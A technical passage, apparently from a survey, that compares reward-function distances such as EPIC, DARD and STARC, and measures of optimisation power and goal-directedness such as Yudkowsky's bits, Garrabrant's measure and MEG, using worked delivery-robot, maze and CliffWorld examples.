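| U and U′ | 0.03 | 0.022 | Mostly agree |
| U and 100U | 99 | 0 | Identical |
| 0.001U and −0.001U | 0.002 | 1 | Opposite |

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance implies a small regret. If a policy is optimal for R₂, its regret under R₁ is at most

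16K·‖R₁‖₂·D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K allows for transitions that an optimal policy makes more often than the coverage distribution samples them. With uniform coverage of 32 states and 4 actions, K could be as high as 4,096. At γ = 0.95, the number multiplying ‖R₁‖₂·D is then about 1.3 million. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance does, but it seldom gives a usable figure for a particular pair.

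In practice the distance predicted performance much better than that. Gleave and colleagues trained reward functions by several methods in a simulated maze, then trained policies on them. Two of the learned functions were at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. Their policies scored −5.47 and −5.57, against −5.19 for a policy trained on the true reward. When they moved the maze's wall and trained new policies, the policies trained on these two functions again did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

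The estimated distance between two reward functions depends on which transitions are used to compare them. One test used a reward function that matched the true one except near a remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. A policy trained on it scored −30.4. Yet when the transitions came from an expert who went straight to the goal, its estimated distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as when the true reward was compared with itself. Mixing in random movement raised the estimate to 0.397.

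Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that EPIC's standard form uses the rewards for impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, because it pairs states at random. A learned reward function's values on such steps are arbitrary because it was never trained on them. Their distance, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment instead. They tested both distances on a function that equalled a shaped copy of the true reward on every possible step and returned random noise on impossible ones. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was up to 0.64, and its DARD distance was 0.

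DARD also correctly ranked two learned rewards for a robot arm that EPIC ranked in the wrong order, even though policies trained on them had very different scores (82 and 33). DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret, and Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect DARD's last term.

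### STARC

Skalse and colleagues set out a family of distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that ignore all three ranking-preserving changes. Each is built in three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Apply a linear map c that gives two reward functions the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its size, such as the square root of the sum of its squared values. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
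3. Measure. Take an ordinary distance between the two normalised functions.

For the first step they suggest a value-adjusted formula. Fix any policy π, and let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s onwards when the agent follows π. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the next state, drawn with the environment's own probabilities. The average over S′ removes redistribution, and the two values remove shaping. What remains is how much the agent gains or loses by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π all along.

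In the depot example, let π be the policy that always drives on. For both R and R′, the formula then gives 0 for each forward step, −0.09 for waiting at the depot and −0.19 for turning back at the gate. Turning back actually loses 0.19, because it delays a delivery worth 1 by two steps and so reduces its value to 0.81.

STARC distances can also be understood geometrically. A policy's score is the sum, over all transitions, of the transition's reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy makes it. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in the space of these visit counts, and the best policy is the one furthest in that direction. Changes to the reward function that don't affect how policies are ranked are directions in which the achievable visit counts never vary. After c removes these changes from two reward functions, a STARC distance measures, up to constant factors,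 the angle between the resulting directions.

Skalse and Abate's standard version is half the straight-line distance between the normalised functions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For the robot's one-step choice, it equals the EPIC distance, so U and U′ are again 0.022 apart.

### Soundness and completeness

J₁ and J₂ are the scores under R₁ and R₂, and range(J₁) is the gap between the best and worst scores under R₁. Skalse and colleagues ask for two properties.

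A distance d is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss. Formally, there is a constant k₁ such that, for all R₁ and R₂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ k₁·range(J₁)·d(R₁, R₂).

In other words, replacing π₁ with a policy that is at least as good under R₂ cannot lose much under R₁. This holds for every such pair of policies, good or bad, so it applies to an agent that has only partly optimised R₂. Dividing the loss by the range avoids the problem with 0.001U and −0.001U, where the loss was small only because all the utilities were small.

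A distance is complete if a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. There is a positive constant k₂ such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies has J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ k₂·range(J₁)·d(R₁, R₂).

(The definition also requires the distance to be zero when all policies tie under both functions.)

All STARC distances are sound and complete, and any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. To see why, let W be the largest possible loss from such a replacement, as a share of the range. For a sound and complete distance d, soundness gives W ≤ k₁d and completeness gives W ≥ k₂d, so d lies between W/k₁ and W/k₂. W is the same whichever distance is used, so these bounds also limit the ratio between any two such distances. The constants depend on the environment and can be large, and two such distances may differ on which of two functions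 is nearer to a third.

For U and U′, the worst pair of policies is Robot 1 and Robot 2. They tie under U, but replacing Robot 1 with Robot 2 loses 0.0492 under U′, which is 5% of the range. No other replacement that is harmless under U loses more under U′.

### Far apart, with the same best policy

Completeness guarantees that some pair of policies will separate two distant reward functions, but not that the optimal policies will. Suppose a third utility function, U″, describes a customer who would rather get a refund than have a parcel left outside. It gives 1 to a hand-over, 0 to a parcel left at the door and 0.96 to a failed delivery. The distance between U and U″ is 0.85, not far below the maximum, yet a robot that always hands over the parcel is optimal for both and scores 1.00 under both. An evaluator who scores only that robot learns nothing about which of the two functions it pursues.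 A robot that always leaves the parcel at the door separates them, since it scores 0.96 under U and 0 under U″.

Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions. They also expect that functions with the same optimal policies can usually be far apart.

In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, one method trains a policy and a reward function together. In two versions of it, the policies scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The reward functions learned with them were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true one. New policies trained from scratch on these reward functions scored only −27.3 and −30.7, a failure that was not evident from the original policies' good scores.

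### What EPIC gets wrong and what it keeps

Skalse and colleagues first object that EPIC's bound measures regret relative to ‖R₁‖₂, the size of the rewards, rather than the range of scores that policies can achieve. The rewards can be enormous even when that range is tiny. Suppose two functions both give a reward of a million for teleporting from the depot to the customer, which is impossible, and are exact opposites on every possible step. The shared million dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero, but the functions rank all policies in opposite orders. EPIC is therefore not sound in any environment.

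EPIC is not complete either. Rewarding a ring at the door with 1 or 0, depending on the answer, gives every policy the same score as rewarding it with 0.5 regardless. But EPIC can assign a positive distance between these two reward schemes, because its standard form removes shaping but not redistribution.

EPIC has the advantage that it does not depend on the environment's dynamics, and its bound also covers environments that nobody has tested. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions on a small grid, one of which has a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. The two have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for the cliff version accepts a smaller penalty to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, and calculating it does not require knowing whether the grid is slippery.

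A STARC distance is calculated for one set of transition probabilities and one discount rate, and a small error in either can change it completely. Suppose a new reward function adds 1,000 to the old one when someone answers a ring at the door and subtracts 1,000 when nobody does. If the customer is home exactly half the time, the expected extra reward is zero, so the two functions are equivalent and the STARC distance is 0. If the customer is home 51% of the time, each ring earns an extra 20 on average, and if the customer is home 49% of the time, each ring loses 20. Either amount is much more than the 1 earned for a delivery. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different sets of transition probabilities, however similar, some reward functions that are equivalent under one set are at the maximum distance of 1 under the other. The same is true of discount rates, except where actions have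 no effect on what happens next.

Skalse and colleagues do not regard the dependence as a serious limitation. To judge a reward function for a new environment, one can calculate the distance with that environment's transitions, and the value-adjusted formula needs only samples of them. This works if the evaluator knows where the agent will operate and can collect data there. Otherwise EPIC is the more cautious choice, since it would place the function with the 1,000s far from the original.

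### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures, including several versions of each distance, on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. Each environment had 32 states and 4 actions, and γ was 0.95. For each measure they calculated the correlation with regret, considering only optimal policies:

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
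| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, value-adjusted | 0.856 |

All three used the same kind of norm. With a different norm, the value-adjusted form reached a correlation of 0.873, while one poor choice of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052. The value-adjusted form beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 matched comparisons, so its advantage is robust but moderate. A correlation across random pairs also does not show how well a distance sorts pairs of nearly identical functions, which is what an evaluator choosing between U and U′ would need.

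A second experiment suggests that this is difficult outside small environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous positions and movements, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. This version ran from 0 to 2:

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
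| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0 because the shaped reward is equivalent to the true one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that all noise adds to the estimated distance because the estimate sums absolute values. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the last distance should be 2 and its estimate was lower. Independent noise in the two functions would move both estimates towards 1.41, the value for unrelated functions. Whatever the cause, an estimate with an error of 0.9 can rank very different rewards but cannot show that two are close.

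### Comparing rewards with less information

Later work has tried to compare reward functions using less data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD become inaccurate when most of the transitions they need are missing. STARC's value functions, they add, can take as much computation as the policies that a direct comparison was meant to avoid computing. Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard form to handle samples with many missing transitions. In tests that included the video game StarCraft II, it was better than earlier distances at recognising which reward functions came from the same agent.

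All these distances compare two reward functions, but nobody has written down a reward function for a person's real preferences. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them for cases where data on the true reward exist. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) use a person's rankings instead. The person compares pairs of trajectories, or of gambles over trajectories, and the researchers check whether a reward function ranks each pair the same way. If P pairs agree, Q disagree and there are no ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 to 1. Shaping and positive scaling leave it unchanged, as long as the trajectories start from the same distribution of states. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient raised by 41% the rate at which they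 picked reward functions that led to good policies. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends its use from tuning rewards to learning them.

The coefficient counts disagreements without weighing them, so it can treat a near tie and a serious conflict alike. Suppose a person's preferences fit U, and they compare each pair of the three certain outcomes. U′ reverses their preference between a hand-over and delivery to the door, which differ by 4% of the range of U. U″ reverses their preference between delivery to the door and failure, which differ by 96% of that range. Both functions get a coefficient of 0.33. Adding gambles helps distinguish them. If the person also compares a certain delivery to the door with an even chance of a hand-over or a failure, the coefficient rises to 0.5 for U′ and falls to 0 for U″.

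## Measuring how unlikely a result would be by chance

Another way to judge how strongly an agent pursues a goal is to compare its results with what would have happened by chance. An agent that reliably brings about a one-in-a-million outcome seems to be steering towards it, unlike one whose results were likely anyway. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) expresses this idea as a number. The number depends on how the utility function ranks the outcomes, not on how much their utilities differ, so a tiny change to the function can alter the number greatly.

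### Optimisation power

The calculation starts from a default distribution p, the probabilities of the outcomes without the agent. If the agent brings about outcome x, its optimisation power is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(U(y) ≥ U(x)),

where y is an outcome drawn at random from p. This is the chance of doing at least as well by default, converted to bits, and each extra bit halves that chance. The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the example of a tidying robot. If the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room counts as 11 bits. When a policy's results are uncertain, we can average the bits over its outcomes.

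For the delivery robots, suppose that a hand-over, a delivery to the door and a failure are equally likely by default:

| | Bits under U | Bits under U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 (always the door) | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Robot 2 (96% hand-overs, 4% failures) | 1.52 | 0.56 |

The robots have the same score under U, but optimisation power distinguishes them. It also distinguishes U from U′ for Robot 1, because a delivery to the door is the second-best of three outcomes under U and counts as log₂(3/2) bits, however close its utility is to that of the best outcome. However, the measure jumps where the top two outcomes tie. Robot 1 gets 0.58 bits under a mixture with 79% of the weight on U′, and 1.58 bits with 81%.

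Yudkowsky treats the number of bits as a measure of how surprised we should be by the result if no optimiser is at work, so he takes a high number as strong evidence of one. A commenter on the post objected that this resembles a common mistake about p-values. We also need to know how likely the result would be with an optimiser present. For example, if any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

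The measure depends heavily on the choice of default. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Alex Altair (2012) could not find a general way to specify the world "in the absence of" an optimiser. The agent might be missing, present but inactive, or acting at random. Altair pointed out in the comments that a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car that does nothing sits still. A driver who avoids a crash would therefore score many bits against the random default and none against the inactive one.

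### An example with 1,024 outcomes

Suppose 1,024 outcomes are equally likely by default and an agent always brings about one of them, x. The utility of x is 1, another 511 outcomes have utility 0.999, and the remaining 512 have utility 0. No other outcome is as good as x, so the default chance of doing as well is 1/1,024 and the agent scores 10 bits.

If the 511 outcomes rise from 0.999 to 1.001, 512 outcomes are at least as good as x, so the default chance is a half and the agent gets 1 bit. The agent's behavior and its score of 1 haven't changed, and its regret has risen only from 0 to 0.001. It would lose the same 9 bits if the 511 outcomes beat x by any smaller amount, or even if they exactly tied with x, because outcomes equal to x count as at least as good.

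An evaluator who chooses the utility function after seeing the result can give 10 bits to an agent that reached any of the top 512 outcomes, because for each of them some function within 0.001 of the original ranks it first. Yudkowsky discusses the same problem with 30 coin flips that give a random-looking string, since someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. He answers that describing the mind's goal and power should shorten the total description of what happens. Here, it takes 9 bits to specify which of the 512 outcomes the goal ranks first, so the net saving after one observation is 1 bit, the same as if all 512 were tied. If the agent keeps reaching the same outcome, each repeat saves another 10 bits while the 9 bits are needed only once, so a consistent record can support the more specific goal even though a single result cannot.

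### Six conditions and one kind of answer

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, looked for a measure that takes account of the sizes of utilities. They wanted it to compare the agent's distribution over outcomes with the default, and to meet six formal conditions:

- Continuity: a small change to either distribution or to the utility function changes the measure only slightly.
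- Scale invariance: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- Zero for no gain: the measure is 0 if the agent's expected utility equals the default's.
- Strict monotonicity: higher expected utility gives a higher value.
- Linearity: if an agent's distribution is a mixture of two others, its value is the average of theirs, weighted in the same proportions.

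A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to get from expected utility, and irrelevant details should not affect it.

Optimisation power is linear and unaffected by scale and shift, but it fails the other three formal conditions. It isn't continuous, as the example with 1,024 outcomes shows. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove this in the same way, by raising the utility of a worse outcome until it ties with a better one. Choosing at random doesn't score zero either. It would average about 1.44 bits if all 1,024 outcomes had different utilities, and only an agent that always gets the worst outcome scores zero. Optimisation power also fails monotonicity. Their counterexample has three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. A certain 3 scores 0.58 bits, while an even chance of 0 or 4 scores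 0.79 bits despite its lower expected utility.

Their main result is that the six conditions together leave only a rescaled expected utility. The proof is short:

1. By linearity, the measure is the average of some number v(x) attached to each outcome.
2. By strict monotonicity, ranking lotteries by their average v gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result then gives v = aU + b, with a positive.
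3. The measure must be zero at the default, which fixes b. What remains is a·(J_U(π) − J_U(p)), the agent's gain in expected utility over the default, in some unit.

The unit can depend on the default and the utility function, but it must grow in proportion to the utilities. One choice is the range from the worst outcome to the best. In the example with 1,024 outcomes, the gain divided by this range moves only from 0.5005 to 0.4990 when the 511 outcomes rise above x. This is stable, but barely different from reporting the score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result only "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet all seven conditions, since a cleverer choice of unit might still prove interesting.

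Strictly, the conditions conflict at the utility function that is zero everywhere. If a utility function gives the agent a positive value, scale invariance keeps that value the same as we shrink the function towards zero. But at zero every outcome is equally good, so the value must be 0. Continuity is therefore possible only if we exclude the function that rates all outcomes equally.

Altair's 2012 proposal, adapted to this setting, divides the gain by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary constant that can be added to every utility. With equal default probabilities, Robot 1 scores 0.47 under U, but 0.03 if we add 10 to every utility.

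MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also tried to add utilities to Yudkowsky's formula. In place of the share of default probability on outcomes at least as good as x, their variant uses the share of default expected utility that comes from those outcomes. It measures each utility from the worst outcome w:

−log₂ [ Σ_{U(y) ≥ U(x)} p(y)(U(y) − U(w)) / Σ p(y)(U(y) − U(w)) ].

Under U, a delivery to the door now gets 0 bits, since hand-overs and door deliveries account for all the default utility above failure. But if we add the outcome "the robot sets fire to the parcel", with a utility of −99 and a default probability of zero, a delivery to the door gets 0.58 bits, even though the possible outcomes are the same as before.

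They argue that a bad enough impossible outcome can make the variant arbitrarily small, but by the formula, the variant rises towards Yudkowsky's original measure as w gets worse. The possible outcomes become almost equally valuable by comparison, so the share of utility approaches the share of probability. Their objection still holds after this correction, because the impossible outcome still changes the answer and, in the limit, removes the influence of utilities altogether. The variant is also discontinuous, falling from about 9 bits to 0 in the example with 1,024 outcomes.

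### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, suggested a nonlinear measure. It equals the smallest disturbance to the default that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the agent did, so any further disturbance the agent caused doesn't count.

The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x)·log₂(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. For an agent that does better than the default, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define Garrabrant's measure as

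min D(p‖p′), over all distributions p′ with J_U(p′) ≥ J_U(π).

For an agent that does worse than the default, the measure is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring the agent's results back up to the default's expected utility. The measure depends only on how the utility function ranks lotteries, so rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it has no effect. The agent's policy affects the measure only through its score, so Robots 1 and 2 both get 0.90 bits under U.

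The paper lists continuity among the properties of this measure. We can test that on the 1,024 outcomes. While x is the unique best, p′ can do as well as always reaching x only by giving x probability one. It then gives probability zero to 1,023 outcomes that the default makes possible, so the divergence is infinite. When the 511 outcomes tie with x, p′ must still give probability zero to the 512 worthless outcomes, so the divergence is again infinite. The measure doesn't jump between these cases, but it is not very informative, because it is also infinite for an agent that always reaches the better of two equally likely outcomes.

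*Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (Shekhar and Agrawal, 2026) studies the same minimum as a limit on how quickly observations can rule out a hypothesis about an average. Garrabrant's measure therefore reflects how quickly samples from the default would show that the default does worse than the agent. A single worthless outcome proves that the default does not always achieve the maximum, which is why the measure is infinite for an agent that always does.

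The jump appears if we reverse the divergence and minimise D(p′‖p). When x is the unique best outcome, this gives log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. With an exact tie, p′ can spread its probability evenly over 512 outcomes, which doubles the default probability of each and gives 1 bit. Both values match Yudkowsky's. The reversed divergence extends his measure from a single result to an average. If its value is G bits, the chance that n default runs do at least as well on average as the agent falls roughly as 2^(−nG).

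Statisticians use both orders. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barrier, Garivier and Stoltz, 2022) studies how to find the option with the highest average reward. Its bounds for a fixed number of trials use the reversed order, while earlier work on reaching a fixed level of confidence used the order in Garrabrant's measure.

### Where continuity fails

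MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel argue that the measure is continuous because it is a composition of continuous functions. This argument has a gap, because the minimum is taken over a set that depends on the utility function. When the tie in the example becomes exact, that set jumps from one distribution to every distribution over 512 outcomes.

For agents that do better than the default, this can cause a jump only if the policy achieves the highest utility of any outcome. To see why, let V be a utility function whose largest gap from U is δ, and let r be how far the policy's score under V falls below V's maximum.

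1. Take the distribution p′ that solves the problem for U. Under V it may no longer do as well as the policy, but it falls short by at most 2δ, because each of their scores has moved by at most δ.
2. Shift a share t = 2δ/(r + 2δ) of its probability to V's best outcome. This makes up the shortfall.
3. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the shift adds at most 10t bits to the reversed divergence. In the original order it adds at most log₂(1 + 2δ/r) bits.

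Applying the same argument with U and V swapped bounds the change in the other direction. If r is positive, both bounds go to zero as δ does, so the measure is continuous there. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018), a paper on choosing between uncertain options, uses a similar step for the original order. For rewards between 0 and 1, raising the required average from μ − ε to μ adds at most ε/(1 − μ) to the minimum, in natural-log units. This bound becomes very loose as μ approaches 1.

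Policies that are almost optimal can still see large changes. Consider agents that usually reach x and otherwise get a worthless outcome. The table compares a gap of 0.001 between x and the 511 other outcomes with an exact tie:

| Agent's score | Original order, gap of 0.001 | Original order, exact tie | Reversed order, gap of 0.001 | Reversed order, exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 10 | 1 |
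| 0.9995 | 5.97 | 4.48 | 4.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 4.97 | 3.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 2.40 | 2.33 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Whether the tie is exact hardly matters for an agent that fails once in 100 attempts, but an agent that fails once in 2,000 loses 3.5 bits when the order is reversed. If the gap were smaller, the measure would be sensitive over a narrower range and would change more steeply within it.

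The score can also jump in the original order, if the default is already as good as possible. Suppose a parcel by default reaches the customer's hands half the time and the doorstep half the time, and both outcomes have utility 1. A robot that always hands it over does no better than the default and scores 0 bits. If the doorstep's utility drops by a billionth, the robot's score becomes infinite. (In the reversed order, it goes from 0 bits to 1.) The claim of continuity is therefore false in either order, though in the original order it fails only in this special case.

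### Orderings or utilities

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel doubt that their search for a new measure of optimisation was well conceived. Utility functions may already be the right measure, so that no other is needed, or the right concept might have nothing to do with utility. They also worry that the analogy with information theory puts form over substance, and that progress needs clear uses to test a measure against. They consider sequences of optimisation events the most interesting direction for further work, because one of Shannon's requirements was that the information from independent events should add up.

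Altair now thinks that optimisation has nothing to do with utility, but started from the opposite view. In the 2012 post, Altair objected that Yudkowsky's measure ignores how much better some outcomes are than others. Two agents might achieve equal utility and have the same default chance of doing better, even though one of them missed far greater gains. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair instead represented the target of optimisation by an ordering of states, "emphatically not a utility function". A probe rolling to the bottom of a crater moves up such an ordering, with lower positions ranked higher, and the process doesn't depend on how much better one position is than another. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair adds that only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between uncertain prospects.

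*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) objects that an order over states isn't enough to compare how well two agents optimise an uncertain environment, and most environments of interest are uncertain in practice. In its example, one agent gets the best state half the time and the third-best half the time, while another gets the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. Converting ranks to bits, as Altair does, allows a comparison. With 1,024 equally likely states and no ties, the first agent averages 9.2 bits and the second 9.0. But if the top four states have utilities 1, 0.999, 0 and 0, the first agent's expected utility is 0.5 and the second's is 0.989. Averaging bits in effect uses a different utility function that depends on the default probabilities.

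Altair replied in the earlier discussion that the work so far covered only deterministic systems, where weights on the ordering had never been necessary. *Order-theoretic optimization*, which explains the same approach, acknowledges that an ordering shows whether a system is improving but usually not which of two systems is optimising more strongly. That comparison typically needs a probability measure or a utility function.

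If optimisation concerns only orderings, the fall from 10 bits to 1 is not a fault in the measure. Raising 511 outcomes from just below x to just above it changes the ordering, and the agent is much less successful under the new one. But an evaluator would still need to know whether each of the 511 outcomes ranks above or below x.

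## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Any policy maximises some utility function, such as the one that gives utility 1 to every history the policy can produce and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses this objection, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised against the idea that maximising expected utility is a sign of having goals. The example is a creature that just twitches. Some utility function ranks that exact series of twitches above everything else, so the creature counts as a perfect maximiser. But the function doesn't help predict the next twitch, because one has to see the twitches before writing the function down.

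A useful measure of goal-directedness has to give little weight to utility functions that merely copy the behaviour. It can limit what the utility function may depend on, penalise complexity, or count how many reward functions a policy would be optimal for. The choice of method also affects whether the measure can distinguish the delivery robot's U from U′.

### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

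The looser sense of "pursue" introduced earlier depends on how well a utility function predicts behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues measure this with maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes that way 80% of the time. The candidate utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

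1. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Anything less random would include habits that the utility function does not explain.
2. With a single decision, these policies all have the same form. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(βU), where β measures how reliably the mouse chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes.
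3. Pick the β that best predicts the mouse's actual choices, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice. Here the best β is ln 2, which predicts the cheese 80% of the time. The average is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the figure for random guessing, which is ln ½ = −0.69.

The result is 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69 nats, the maximum with two options. Ten choices by the 80% mouse provide about 1.9 nats of evidence for the fitted policy over random choice, which means they are typically about seven times as probable under the fitted policy.

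Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utility function would improve its predictions of a reliable mouse, raising the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018. With β free, doubling the utilities only halves the best β. The best β can also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd could put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

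### The same score gives the same MEG

For a known utility function, MEG depends on the policy only through its score. This follows from a formula that MacDermott and colleagues use to compute it in Markov decision processes. As β increases, the accuracy of the prediction changes at the rate

J_U(π) − J_U(π_β),

where π_β is the predicting policy. At β = 0 the prediction is a random guess, and the accuracy is zero for every π. Two policies with the same score therefore have the same accuracy at every β, and the same maximum.

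Robots 1 and 2 both score 0.96 under U, so MEG for U cannot distinguish them. Suppose each robot chooses one of the three outcomes on each trip. The best prediction using U is then that each robot hands over 52% of parcels, leaves 46% at the door and fails to deliver 2%, which is not how either robot behaves.

| | MEG for U | MEG for U′ | MEG for the best-fitting function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 (always the door) | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
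| Robot 2 (96% hand-overs, 4% failures) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

Comparing the two functions helps. U′ predicts Robot 1 perfectly, while U predicts Robot 2 slightly better than U′ does. But the evaluator can only make this comparison if they have already thought of U′. Reaching the maximum of 1.10 nats also doesn't single out U′, because every function that ranks the door above the other two outcomes gets the same score, including one that ranks failure second.

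If we search over all utility functions, the ones that fit Robot 2's behaviour best assign slightly more utility to a hand-over than to a failure, and far less to the door than to either, because the robot sometimes fails and never uses the door. These functions predict its behaviour very well, but they describe poorly what it was built to do, because it drops parcels by accident.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contrived-utility objection by measuring MEG towards variables that exclude the agent's own actions, such as the states of the environment. If a utility function could depend on actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum for some function. With the restriction, the twitching creature can get a high value only if it has some consistent effect on the world. The restriction makes no difference for the delivery robot, because each action has its own outcome, so a robot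 that always fails to deliver also gets 1.10 nats for some function.

### What happens at a tie

For a policy that does better than chance in a one-step choice, MEG equals the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure, with a random choice of action as the default. MEG therefore jumps in the same place as that measure.

Suppose a policy always picks the same one of four actions, which is worth 1. A second action is worth 0.999 and the other two are worth 0. No other policy does as well, so its MEG is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the second action were worth 1.001 instead, the most random policy with the same expected utility would split its choices almost evenly between the top two actions, and MEG would fall to 0.69 nats even though the policy hasn't changed.

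Occasional mistakes smooth the jump, as they did for Garrabrant's measure. If the policy picks its usual action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, MEG is 0.60 when the rival action is worth slightly less than the usual one and 0.59 when it is worth slightly more. Both values are far below 1.39, even though the policy is still very consistent. Someone trying carelessly to maximise this utility function would take the rival action about half the time, and almost never taking it adds little to the policy's MEG.

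MEG reaches its maximum only when the agent's policy is the unique best one or the unique worst one. This makes sense for a measure of evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, because the more policies are optimal, the more likely an agent is to follow one of them by accident. If the utility function is constant, every policy is optimal and MEG is zero. The same property would be a defect in a measure of how well an agent does, since an agent shouldn't be penalised because other policies would have done equally well.

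The same reasoning applies to an example from Rajcic and Søgaard, who replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random way to achieve it is to choose at random, so the only available prediction is a random guess and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard suspect instead that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed under MEG depends on how one formalises the situation. They are right that a zero is uninformative here, since every behaviour gets it and it therefore can't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

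### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Each step gives a reward of 10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. At each move, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than intended.

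They enlarged the goal region from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each size. They then measured MEG for the true reward and for the best utility function they could find with a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
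| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The values are large because they add up over many moves. MEG for the true reward roughly halves as the goal region grows (with a slight rise at the end), since more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach. MEG for the fitted function hardly changes. With four goal squares, the optimal policy still goes to the nearest ones, so it does equally well on a narrower goal with only those squares. Fewer policies do well on the narrower goal, so success there is stronger evidence.

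In the first row, the fitted function scores lower than the true reward, at 34.3 against 37.8, even though a search that includes the true reward should find something at least as good. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can stop at a local optimum, so it only gives a lower bound.

In this experiment with four goal squares, the researchers computed the policy from a reward that treats all four alike, but a function that favours some of them predicts the policy much better than that reward does. A higher MEG therefore does not identify the function that produced the policy.

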